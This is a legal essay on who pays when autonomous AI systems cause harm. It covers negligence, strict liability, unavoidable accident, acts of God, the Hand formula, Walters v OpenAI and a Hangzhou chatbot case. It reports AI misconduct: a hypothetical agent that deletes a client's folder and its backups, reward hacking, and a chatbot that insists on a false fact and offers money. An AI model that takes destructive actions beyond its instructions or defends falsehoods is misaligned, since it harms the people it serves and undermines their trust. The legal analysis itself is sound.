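# Harm by Autonomous Systems: Negligence, User Fault or Unavoidable Accident

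## The question and the legal terms it needs

Liability for harm by autonomous systems belongs to private law, the law under which people and companies claim compensation from one another. It concerns unintended damage done by a machine or program while no person was approving its individual steps. One example is an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions.

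In an invented case, a bookkeeping firm rents an AI agent from a software company, which built the agent on a model from an AI developer. The firm's office manager tells the agent to tidy the shared drive. The agent treats one customer's folder as a set of duplicates and deletes it, backups included, and the customer spends £40,000 reconstructing three years of accounts. The developer had tested the model at length and never seen this happen. The software company had followed the developer's guidance. The office manager had not mentioned deletion. All three say they could not have known the agent would delete the folder.

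In the usual vocabulary, the AI company is the developer, the software company that put the agent into service is the deployer, and the bookkeeping firm is the user. The firm counts as the user because an employer is normally responsible for what its staff do in the course of their work. A court could find that the developer designed the system carelessly, in which case the developer pays the £40,000. It could find fault with the deployer, perhaps for giving the agent permission to erase backups, or with the user, for running it on a live drive with a vague instruction, and then that company pays. If the court finds nobody at fault, the customer bears the loss despite having done nothing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of English lawyers, says in this case that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in a statement summarised in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement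 on liability for AI harms* (2026). Courts can also divide a loss among several careless parties, but they cannot assign any of it to the agent.

### The steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is the most general claim the customer can bring. It is a tort, which is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court will award compensation. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. To win a negligence case, a claimant has to establish a duty, a breach of that duty, a factual cause, a legal cause and damage.

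The defendant must first have owed the claimant a duty to take care. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) says that motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers, while doctors owe their patients the stricter standard of the medical community. The duty does not depend on a contract. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the English case that established the modern rule, the producer of a bottle of ginger beer with a snail in it was liable even though it had sold only to a retailer.

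That broad duty covers injury to people and physical property. Courts are much less willing to recognise a duty to protect others from pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or physical damage, and the bookkeeping customer's £40,000 may well be such a loss. Ramakrishnan gives the starker example of a developer who carelessly releases a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. He argues that under existing doctrine nobody is liable to the consumer in negligence, because nobody owed a duty. He calls this the "remedial black-hole" problem. The bookkeeping customer could lose for the same reason, before the court considered whether anyone was careless.

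Breach means falling short of the care a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. The court judges the defendant's conduct by what they knew or should have known at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove breach. A developer that tested for destructive behaviour and made the agent ask before deleting anything may have done enough, even though the records are gone. When a court concludes that an accident was nobody's fault, it usually means that nobody breached their duty of care.

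Factual cause is the "but for" test: would the harm have happened without the breach? Suppose the software company carelessly left out a confirmation prompt. If the office manager would have clicked "yes" without reading it, the omission made no difference and the company is not liable for it. (Special rules apply where two causes would each have been enough.)

Legal cause, which American lawyers call proximate cause, limits liability to consequences close enough to the breach. The Congressional Research Service describes the question as whether the connection was sufficiently direct "as a matter of public policy", which acknowledges that judges decide where liability should end as well as finding facts. Defendants usually argue that no reasonable person would have expected harm of this kind, or that some later event, an intervening cause, broke the connection. In an AI case, a defendant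 might make a new version of the second argument, that the system's own unpredicted output was the intervening cause. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (July 2025) raises this possibility. The Law Commission is the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, but this discussion paper proposes none.

The last element is damage, which means a loss of a type the law compensates. A broken arm or a burnt warehouse clearly qualifies. Deleted data is less certain, and whether the customer has a claim in negligence at all can depend on whether a court treats the data as property or as mere information whose loss costs money.

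### Burden of proof, strict liability and contract

The claimant carries the burden of proof on each of these steps, and the standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. The result is generally all or nothing. If the evidence shows a 60 per cent chance that the missing prompt caused the loss, the customer recovers the whole £40,000, and at 40 per cent the customer recovers nothing. Doubt therefore helps defendants, especially when there are several. A customer who can show that one of three companies must have been careless, but not which one, may fail against all three unless the court applies an exception.

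This means that "nobody was at fault" covers two situations. Everyone involved may have taken reasonable care, or somebody may have been careless but the claimant could not prove it, because the expert evidence cost too much or the technical records were trade secrets. The second situation worries Ramakrishnan. When a model has behaved outrageously, he expects the injured person will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but the expense of finding it lowers settlements and deters some people from suing. He would let a claimant reach the jury with evidence of the malfunction alone. Courts already allow something similar for accidents that do not ordinarily happen without negligence, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

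Under strict liability, a person is liable for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives two standard examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*: rubble from a neighbour's dynamite hits you, or the neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour must pay in both cases because blasting and keeping a tiger are uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

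Product liability is the more familiar form. Someone injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving carelessness. One justification is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured person can. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must still prove, among other things, that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in a million runs, it has caused harm, but whether it is defective is a separate question.

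It is also unclear whether an AI agent counts as a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Britain's strict liability regime dates from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lawmakers wrote with tangible goods in mind and which covers personal injury and certain property damage. The Law Commission opened a consultation on the Act in October 2026, and its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals to cover software and AI systems and to compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data. If something like that becomes law, a claimant in the bookkeeping customer's position might no longer need to show that anyone was careless, but the customer cannot rely on that now.

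Contract works differently from both. In *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote that the parties to a contract more or less fix their liabilities by agreement, while liability in tort does not depend on the wrongdoer's consent. The bookkeeping customer has a contract only with the bookkeeping firm. If that contract contains an unqualified promise to preserve the records, the firm has broken it, and having taken care is no defence. The economic nature of the loss is also much less of an obstacle to a claim in contract. The firm can then claim against the software company under their contract, and the software company against the developer. What each recovers depends on the wording. A clause capping the software company's liability at a month's fees would leave the bookkeeping firm bearing nearly all of the £40,000 loss, whoever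 was to blame.

### Why an AI agent is hard to place

Courts have already applied these rules to railways, lifts and pharmaceuticals. Several features of AI agents make the rules awkward to apply, though only some of the difficulty is specific to AI.

An agent chooses its own steps. In the Law Commission's example, a person asks an agent to book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into parts, picks a destination, searches for rooms, perhaps negotiates with the hotel's own agent, and pays. The person specified none of these steps. In the bookkeeping case, a human told the agent to tidy and the agent chose to delete, so anyone who blames the office manager has to explain why a reasonable manager would have expected that instruction to lead to deletion.

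Its outputs are also not fully predictable. In older rule-based programs, a person wrote the rules, and the same input produced the same output. Modern systems learn their behaviour from data, and they sometimes reach a goal by a route their developers neither intended nor wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. This matters for breach and legal cause because both depend on what a careful person would have anticipated.

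Autonomous systems can also be opaque, meaning that it is hard to find out why a system did what it did. This is partly due to commercial secrecy. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin court relied partly on a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS to sentence an offender, who could not examine its method because it was a trade secret. But some opacity would remain even if every company disclosed how its systems were built. The Law Commission quotes the AI developer Anthropic's remark about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". It also warns that a model's own account of how it reached an answer is not necessarily reliable. For a claimant, opacity mainly makes it harder to prove factual cause, because showing that better testing would have saved the records requires some idea of what went wrong.

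Finally, several firms may be involved in supplying an agent, and real supply chains can be longer than the one in the bookkeeping story. The Law Commission describes a hospital diagnostic system in which one company trains the underlying model, another adapts it for diagnosis, a specialist firm helps to prepare the data, and another company writes the surrounding software. The healthcare provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the system exactly as intended and so committed no breach. The data firm may have had far more influence on the diagnosis but no contact with patients. Courts consider both how close a defendant was to the victim and how much control it had, and in these chains the closest company may not be the one with the most control. Long supply chains are an old problem, as the ginger beer case shows, but it remains unclear what duty each participant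 in an AI chain owes.

No legal system appears to treat an AI agent as a person that can be a defendant, although suing the agent would be simpler. The Law Commission states that in England and Wales AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be sued or prosecuted. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot named Sophia, which some commentators saw as a publicity stunt. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, but it dropped the idea as unnecessary in 2020. Legislatures could create such a status, since companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand already have legal personality. But an agent with no money of its own could not pay damages, and its developer might use it to avoid liability.

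### The liability gap

The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases where the agent cannot be liable and no person or company behind it is liable either. Its example is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, although the makers tested it rigorously and met every applicable standard. Nobody can discover why; the robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that incapacitating the child would keep the house cleaner. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable after an enormous number of harmless tests, but the Law Commission sees a difficulty with this, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism need not be. The makers have a better defence on breach, because if they took all reasonable precautions they were not negligent, and the claim fails however foreseeable the injury was.

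Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, states the worry in theoretical terms. On one well-known account, tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the harm they cause their victims. The argument is that if a machine's harmful behaviour developed through its own learning, and nobody can trace it to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user, then there is no wrongdoer to connect to the victim. Faultless victims would then bear the losses from the machines' accidents.

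The Law Commission thinks autonomy could create liability gaps but will not necessarily do so, and it finds it hard to predict where they would appear. It also points out that much of the harm humans cause already goes uncompensated because nobody committed a wrong. A gap would call for reform only if it were unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to how the problem is framed. She prefers to speak of "AI-mediated" harm and fears that talk of autonomous machines will lead courts to miss human fault. She argues that human control has been dispersed among many actors but has not disappeared, since people chose the model, the training data and the learning method, and other people decided where to use the result. She also argues that current systems produce identical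 outputs given identical inputs and conditions, and that most of their apparent unpredictability comes from the surroundings in which they run.

Kim and the Law Commission disagree less than they first appear to. Kim accepts that the main difficulty is tracing harm back through so many people, and the Law Commission accepts that there are always people in the chain. If Kim is right, a court will always have human decisions to examine, including in the bookkeeping case. But in negligence the customer recovers the £40,000 only if one of those decisions was careless.

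## Unavoidable accident: harm that reasonable care would not have prevented

When none of those decisions was careless, lawyers call the loss an unavoidable accident, or in older cases an inevitable accident. The phrase is misleading because more care than the law requires would often have prevented the harm. The software company in the bookkeeping case could have paid somebody to watch every run of the agent. If a reasonable company would not have done that, and nobody else was careless, the loss of the records is legally unavoidable. The term is broader than "act of God", which requires a natural event.

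### How fault became the test

According to the California Supreme Court in *Butigan v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1958), courts once held a defendant strictly liable if his voluntary act directly injured someone, unless he proved that the accident was inevitable. Exactly what he had to prove is unclear, but the defense apparently covered people who were utterly without fault.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court changed this in *Brown v. Kendall* (1850). George Kendall raised a stick to part two fighting dogs, one of them his own, and accidentally hit George Brown in the eye. The trial judge told the jury that if Kendall had no duty to part the dogs, he was liable unless he proved that he had used extraordinary care or that Brown had been careless. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw rejected this instruction. He held that parting the dogs was a lawful act, so Kendall owed only the care of a prudent person,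 and Brown had to prove that Kendall had not taken it. The court ordered a new trial. The law-review history *Unavoidable Accident* counts the case among the landmarks after which the blameworthiness of the act began to matter.

Ordinary care varies with the situation. Shaw's example was a man firing a gun, who needs less caution on an open marsh than in a town. By the same reasoning, a company that runs an agent on a test copy of a drive needs less caution than one that lets it erase a customer's only records. Shaw defined an inevitable accident as one the defendant could not have avoided with the kind and degree of care the situation required.

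### When a machine fails and nobody knows why

Kendall caused the injury with his own arm. When a machine causes harm, its owner usually knows far more about it than the victim does, so the shipping courts of the 1890s made owners explain what had gone wrong. A ship called the *Merchant Prince* was coming down the River Mersey in daylight when its steering jammed and it ran into an anchored vessel. The owners blamed a hidden defect in the steam steering gear. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal reversed him in March 1892, according to the case history in ICLR's *The Merchant Prince (No 2)*.

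Lord Justice Fry said the owners could succeed either by identifying the cause and showing that its result was inevitable, or by listing every possible cause and showing the same for each. The owners did neither. Their steering chain was new, new chains were known to stretch, and a loose chain was liable to kink and stop the wheel from turning. That was the probable cause, and the judges thought the owners should have foreseen it and guarded against it. The Exchequer Court of Canada later repeated Lord Justice Fry's test.

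Two years later an American court applied the same test and excused the owners. In the Sixth Circuit's *Weeks v. Wilson Transit Co* (1894), the wire rope that worked the rudder of a ship called the *Olympia* snapped, and the ship swerved into another vessel. The judges went through the possible causes in turn:

- Visible wear was unlikely. The rope was less than two seasons old, such ropes lasted about three years, and the mate had reported the gear sound a few hours earlier. It had broken the year before, but only because a warped block had chafed it, and the owners had since removed the block and cut out the damaged part.
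- The evidence did not suggest that anyone had mishandled the steering engine.
- A submerged log might have struck the rudder, but nobody could have guarded against a hidden obstruction.
- That left a flaw inside the rope, which the owners could have found only by taking it to pieces.

On each version of events, the owners had taken reasonable care, so they were not liable for the other ship's loss. The judges allowed that a strain might have come from "some undefinable law of steam known only by capricious manifestations".

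That last remark treats the caprice of a poorly understood technology as a possible excuse, which may appeal to AI developers, but the *Olympia*'s owners had to do much more than point to caprice. The court said that a broken rope explained the collision, but the owners still had to explain why the rope broke. Similarly, a company that says its agent "hallucinated" has described the failure without showing that reasonable care would not have prevented it. Under Fry's second route, the company would have to list the plausible causes, such as poor training data, excessive permissions or an ambiguous instruction, and show that it had taken reasonable care over each.

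Whether a company has to do this depends on who carries the burden of proof. The shipowners had to explain themselves because running into a ship at anchor is, on its face, evidence of negligence. In an ordinary claim, the victim carries the burden under *Brown v. Kendall*. If nobody can find out why an agent deleted a folder, the victim loses under the ordinary rule, but the company may well lose under the shipping rule. A judge could bring the case somewhat closer to the shipping rule by applying *res ipsa loquitur* to the deletion.

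### The unconscious driver and the stalled taxi

In April 1967 Thomas Jenner had an epileptic seizure while driving home from work, and his car went through the wall of a bicycle shop and injured Maxine Hammontree, one of the shop's owners. Jenner knew he had epilepsy, but his last reported seizure was in 1953. He took his medication and regularly saw his doctor, who reported to the state licensing authority and thought it safe for him to drive. He had no warning of the 1967 seizure.

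In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), the Hammontrees dropped their negligence claim and argued that a driver who knows he might lose consciousness should be strictly liable. The California Court of Appeal rejected the argument. California already made sellers strictly liable for defective products, but the judges said this was because sellers belong to a business enterprise that should bear the cost of the injuries its products cause. They said a private motorist was in a different position, and that the legislature would have to design any new system of compensation for accident victims. In *Bashi v. Wodarz* (1996), the same court repeated an older rule that when a driver faints through no fault of his own and hurts a blameless passenger, the passenger bears the loss.

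*Hammontree* is useful for AI cases because Jenner and his doctor knew that some risk of a seizure remained, though he could not have predicted that particular one. He was not liable because he had reduced the risk as far as a careful person would. A firm that uses an agent with a known but low error rate can make the same argument. The argument is harder for the company that sells the agent, because the judges distinguished Jenner from businesses that sell products.

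California's highest court had already dealt directly with the plea of unavoidable accident in *Butigan*. A taxi turned left across a Los Angeles boulevard and an oncoming car hit it, injuring the passenger, Mrs Butigan. The taxi driver said that his engine had stalled on the centre line. The cab had been in the company's garage for stalling the day before, and the likely cause was that someone had set the carburettor too lean to save petrol. The trial judge instructed the jury that the law recognises "an unavoidable or inevitable accident", and the jury found for the taxi company, its driver and the other motorist.

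The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment and disapproved the instruction. A defendant who pleads unavoidable accident is only denying that he was negligent or that his negligence caused the injury, and the claimant already has to prove both. The judges feared that a separate instruction would suggest a separate defence. Jurors might decide that the stall was unavoidable without asking whether the company had maintained the engine badly or whether the driver, knowing that it stalled, should have taken more care. Justice Schauer, dissenting, thought the phrase gave jurors a positive description of something they would otherwise have to understand as a series of negatives.

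The majority had the better argument on these facts, and an AI case could easily go wrong in the same way. An agent's strange output is vivid, like a stalled engine, so a jury could accept it as the whole explanation even if the developer had skipped a test or the deployer had seen the same behaviour the week before.

### The German rule on equipment failure

California's judges were willing to call some mechanical failures unavoidable. In *Parker v. Womack* (1951), which *Butigan* later partly overruled, the California Supreme Court approved the old instruction for accidents beyond an ordinary prudent person's control, and the text on FindLaw lists an unforeseen brake failure as an example. German law does not treat a brake failure as unavoidable.

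Under Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the holder of a motor vehicle, roughly its keeper, is strictly liable for injury and damage that its operation causes. The holder's general excuse against a pedestrian's claim is force majeure. When vehicles collide and their holders claim against each other, section 17(3) also excuses a holder for an "unavoidable event", but only if the holder and the driver both observed all due diligence and the event was not due to a defect in the vehicle or a malfunction of its equipment. The owner of a lorry with a hidden flaw in a steering cable, in the same position as the *Olympia*'s owners, would meet the first condition but not the second.

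The German Federal Court of Justice's *BGHZ 29, 163* (1959) explains the thinking. A lorry broke down on the autobahn one night in 1951, and the driver of another lorry ran into it and was killed. He had been grossly inattentive, but the court still upheld a ruling that the owner of the broken-down lorry could recover only half of his loss, because a stationary lorry on a motorway is itself a danger for which its holder is responsible. Although engine failure had forced the stop, the statute then in force excluded technical failure as an excuse, and the judges said its protection would lose much of its value if a breakdown took the vehicle outside strict liability. Austria's Supreme Court reached a similar result under its own statute in *2 Ob 284/75* (1976), holding that an unavoidable event must act on the vehicle or driver from outside, so a failure of either does not count. A seizure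 like Jenner's would seem to fail that test.

A self-driving car's software is part of the car, so it seems fairly clear that if it freezes or misreads a junction, the holder cannot call that an unavoidable event, however well the car was maintained and however inexplicable the fault. Other parts of the German Act also extend liability for automated driving. The cap on compensation for deaths and injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million when an automated driving function caused the damage, and the exemption for very slow vehicles does not cover those driving autonomously.

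A harder case is software that works as its makers intended but still makes mistakes at a known rate. A vision system that misses one pedestrian in ten million has arguably not malfunctioned, since nobody expected it to be perfect. Given the 1959 court's reasoning about purpose, a German judge would probably still reject the excuse, because the danger comes from inside the vehicle. The holder would have a better argument if the interference came from outside, such as a forged satellite signal. The Act covers only road traffic, so it doesn't help the bookkeeping customer, but it shows that legislators can make an operator liable for a machine's internal failures without making the operator liable for everything.

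### How much care is reasonable

When liability depends on fault, a court has to decide how much care was enough. The best-known method comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, a court should compare the burden with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

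The US Supreme Court had expressed a similar idea in the nineteenth century, in a case about carriers who examined a damaged package without knowing that it contained nitroglycerine. The Court held that the carriers had to take the care a prudent person would take if the whole risk were their own. Such a person would spend $15 to avoid an expected loss of $180 but not $60 to avoid one of $10.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance on each run of causing a $400,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $200 a run. A confirmation step that costs $15 a run would prevent 90 per cent of these losses, saving an average of $180 a run, so omitting it is negligent. With the step in place, the expected loss is $20 a run. A further measure, perhaps a second system that reviews each action, would cost $60 a run and halve the remaining loss, saving $10, so a reasonable company can leave it out.

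The value of a precaution depends on which others are already in place. Together, the two measures cost $75 and save $190, but nearly all of the saving comes from the confirmation step. Without that step, the $60 measure would save half of $200, or $100, and omitting it would be negligent. A claimant who argues that the defendant should have done more therefore has to name a particular measure and show what it would have added to the existing precautions.

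A company that leaves out the $15 step has an expected liability of $200 a run, compared with nothing if it takes the step. When a loss occurs without the step, there is a 90 per cent chance that the step would have prevented it. The all-or-nothing rule therefore makes the company pay every victim in full, including the 10 per cent whom the step would not have saved, unless the evidence shows that a particular loss would have happened anyway.

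Over a million runs, a company that uses the confirmation step should expect about 50 losses of $400,000 each, or $20 million in total. It could not predict which customers would suffer them, and it would owe those customers nothing in negligence because the law treats the losses that remain despite the step as unavoidable. A developer who says that nobody could have predicted an accident may therefore be right about the individual event, even though the rate of such accidents was predictable.

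The formula is harder to apply in real cases. Nobody knows the failure rate of a new agent to within a factor of two, and courts usually ask juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done rather than to apply an equation. A confirmation step may also prevent far fewer losses than its designers expect if users click through it without reading. The formula is most useful for showing what the parties disagree about.

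### Whether to run the agent at all

One objection is that courts apply this reasoning too narrowly, because they ask whether the defendant took the known precautions but seldom whether the activity was worth its risks. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects judges to treat AI cases the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those capabilities at all.

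The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1980, distinguishing how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care pays for none of the remaining harm, and so has no financial reason to consider it when deciding how much to do. In the example above, suppose that each run is worth $12 to the company after all its costs, including the confirmation step. The company will run the agent even though each run causes other people an expected loss of $20. Under strict liability, it would have to pay that $20 and would stop.

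Hand's formula could in principle deal with this, because not running the agent is also a precaution, one that costs $12 and prevents $20 of expected loss. But a court would have to value the whole activity, including benefits to customers and others that never appear in the company's accounts. Judges are much better placed to decide whether a confirmation step was missing. A counterpart to Shavell's argument applies to victims. People who know they will be compensated have less reason to limit their own exposure, for instance by storing fewer irreplaceable records where an agent can reach them.

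Defendants can reply more directly that a company held liable despite taking every reasonable precaution is being held strictly liable, whatever the court calls it. That seems right about negligence, but it doesn't answer Weil, who openly favours strict liability for such cases and thinks AI companies will still have strong reasons to invest if their products are as valuable as he expects. Several bills would move the law towards strict liability. Unless one passes, courts are likely to make the same argument as the defendants, as a judge in Georgia did in 2025.

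### Two rulings on false chatbot answers

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely described the complaint as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl learned of the error within 90 minutes. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the case without a trial on 19 May 2025.

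Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT to the public knowing that it would invent things. This is close to the activity-level objection, and the judge rejected it. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her order, in which she wrote that on this argument a developer could not operate a large language model at all without being liable for its mistakes, however much care it took. "That is not a negligence standard," she concluded. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside brief that had suggested a better question, which was whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false statements. He needed to identify a missing precaution like the $15 step in the worked example.

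OpenAI's care satisfied the judge because the company had gone to great lengths to train and refine the model to reduce false output, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports, and had repeatedly warned users that mistakes could happen. This supports developers less than it seems to, because Walters offered no evidence to contradict OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts industry-leading, or to show what a reasonable publisher would have done. Goldman also points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard against which a court will measure it. The claim would have failed anyway, because Riehl did not believe the output, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and proof of negligence alone would not have been enough for a public figure like him, as the ABA Journal notes. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations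 and defamation liability* (2026) describes the case as significant, but as one that failed on fairly conventional grounds and left important questions open.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China gave a fuller account of what a careful provider must do. In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court announced the ruling on 29 December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, though the lawyer Ivy Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January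 2026. Neither side appealed.

The judges held that the chatbot's promise was not binding, since an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make offers. They then applied fault liability rather than strict product liability, for four reasons set out in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. A general chatbot has no single purpose against which to inspect its quality, its answers are not normally very dangerous, the provider cannot adequately foresee or control them, and strict liability might hold back the industry. The third reason is open to Shavell's objection. Even if a provider cannot foresee a particular answer, it may be able to estimate how often answers will be wrong, and it decides how widely to offer the service.

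The court said that a provider has three duties. It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with immediate warnings where important interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy. The Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao, commenting in 浙江法治报, reads the first as a duty to achieve a result, so that a provider is at fault as soon as prohibited content appears. The duty about accuracy requires only reasonable efforts. It was enough that this provider had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. The man had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false answer had affected his application. CTILS reports that the court said providers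 of services such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements.

Both courts gave considerable weight to warnings, which is reasonable when the danger is that a reader will believe a false statement. Warnings are much less effective when an agent acts on its own. A notice that the agent may make mistakes might lead the office manager in the bookkeeping case to check its work, but the agent could already have deleted the folder by then, and the customer would never have seen the notice. A court applying Hand's formula to that case would have more reason to look at the agent's permissions, the backups and the missing confirmation prompt.

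## Acts of God, and what happens when negligence is mixed in

A plea of unavoidable accident only denies fault, so it does not help a defendant who is liable without fault, though a plea of act of God sometimes does. An act of God is a natural event that involves no human action and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or guarded against. An AI company cannot use this defence for its own agent's behaviour, because a program's behaviour is not a natural event. But agents depend on electricity, networks and sensors, and a storm can interrupt all of them. The older cases are useful here because in many of them a flood or a fire did the damage but somebody's carelessness contributed to it.

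### What counts as an act of God

The defence succeeded in the English Court of Appeal in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876). A landowner's ornamental lakes had stood for many years without harming anyone. On 18 June 1872, after exceptionally heavy rain, the lakes overflowed, their dams gave way, and the water carried off the county's bridges downstream. The jury found no negligence, but the landowner still needed an excuse because of the strict rule in the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), that a person who collects something on their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The judge who framed the rule had said that an act of God might perhaps be an excuse. The Court of Appeal held that this flood was one because nobody could reasonably have anticipated its size, even though the landowner might have prevented the damage if she had anticipated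 it.

The claimant reasonably replied that the water already in the lakes must have helped to break the dams, so the flood was not the only cause. Lord Justice Mellish answered that the floodwater was in law "the sole proximate cause", since the last drop makes the cup overflow. This is unconvincing as physics, because a cup overflows because of all the water in it. His better point was that the stored water would have been harmless by itself.

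The defence failed in *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation* (1917). The town of Greenock had turned the valley of a small stream into a park by putting the stream into a culvert and filling in the valley, which left the road alongside as the lowest ground. When exceptionally heavy rain fell for over an hour, the culvert could not carry the water, which ran down the road and brought down the retaining walls of two railways. The House of Lords held the town liable, both in this case and in a companion appeal involving the Caledonian Railway. Lord Chancellor Finlay said that anyone who replaces a stream's natural channel must provide one that can carry the water brought down "even by extraordinary rainfall", and that the damage resulted directly from blocking the channel.

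One way to reconcile the two decisions is to ask what would have happened if the defendant had built nothing. In Greenock the valley would have carried the water away safely. Lord Wrenbury thought the town would have been liable even if the culvert had overflowed only after the walls fell, because its works had put more water on the road. In *Nichols* the flood would have come down the valley even without the lakes. But the Lords also demanded more foresight than the judges of 1876 had, since they thought a builder should expect an extraordinarily violent flood from time to time. An English judge took a similar view a year earlier in *Baldwin's Ltd v Halifax Corporation* (1916), where a poorly drained hillside road sent rainwater onto mills in the valley. The rain was heavy, but care could have guarded against the flooding.

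A defendant pleading act of God must show that reasonable precautions would not have prevented the harm, not that prevention was impossible. In *Nugent v Smith* (1876), a mare being shipped from London to Aberdeen panicked and struggled in rough weather, and died of her injuries. The jury blamed the weather and the mare's fright, and found no negligence by the crew. The Court of Appeal excused the shipowner, holding that it was enough if "no reasonable precaution under the circumstances" could have prevented the loss. The shipowner could presumably have hired a groom to stay with the mare day and night, or waited in port for calm weather, but the law did not require either.

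The requirement that there be no human agency is harder to define, because people have nearly always done something to expose the property to natural forces. In *Michaels v. New York Central Railroad* (1864), a New York Court of Appeals case about goods soaked in a railway's freight house, Judge Wright said that "any admixture of human means" defeats the defence. He relied on *Smith v. Shepherd*, an old English case in which a flood had reshaped a bank at the entrance to Hull harbour, and a ship had sunk there with a floating mast tied to it. A carrier's vessel struck the mast and was forced towards the altered bank. The carrier was liable without any negligence because the immediate cause was the mast, which people had put there, and not the flood.

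Wright went further and said that the railway's decision to store the goods near the river, even if it was not careless, was enough human agency to defeat the defence. On that view, a carrier could almost never use the defence. Chief Judge Denio would not commit himself to Wright's definition, and most of the judges sided with Denio. A more workable version is that human agency must be absent from the event itself. The defence then excludes a flood from a broken water main but can cover a river flood, even though people chose to build beside the river.

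### Why the defence matters mainly under strict liability

The act of God defence adds very little in an ordinary negligence claim. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a flood or guarded against it, the defendant did not breach its duty and needs no other defence. In *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), ice around a water company's fire plug stopped water from escaping in the usual way, and the water flooded a house. The householder's side argued that this was not an act of God because the company's staff could see the ice. Baron Alderson treated the case as one about negligence instead, and found no evidence of it to put to a jury.

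The defence matters when the defendant would otherwise be liable without fault, as the owner of the lakes would have been. In the nineteenth century the usual example was a common carrier, a business that carried goods for anyone who paid. It was liable for any loss not caused by an act of God or of a public enemy, such as an invading army. The New Jersey Supreme Court explained in 1853 that carriers owed more than reasonable care because the owner of lost goods can seldom prove what happened to them, while the carrier's employees usually know and have good reason to excuse themselves.

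### How forecasting has narrowed the defence

Long weather records let engineers estimate how often a river will reach a given height. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year has about a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in 30 years, so the owner of a dam meant to last that long can hardly call it unforeseeable. Engineers can predict the rate of such floods but not when one will come, as with the rare agent failures in the earlier worked example.

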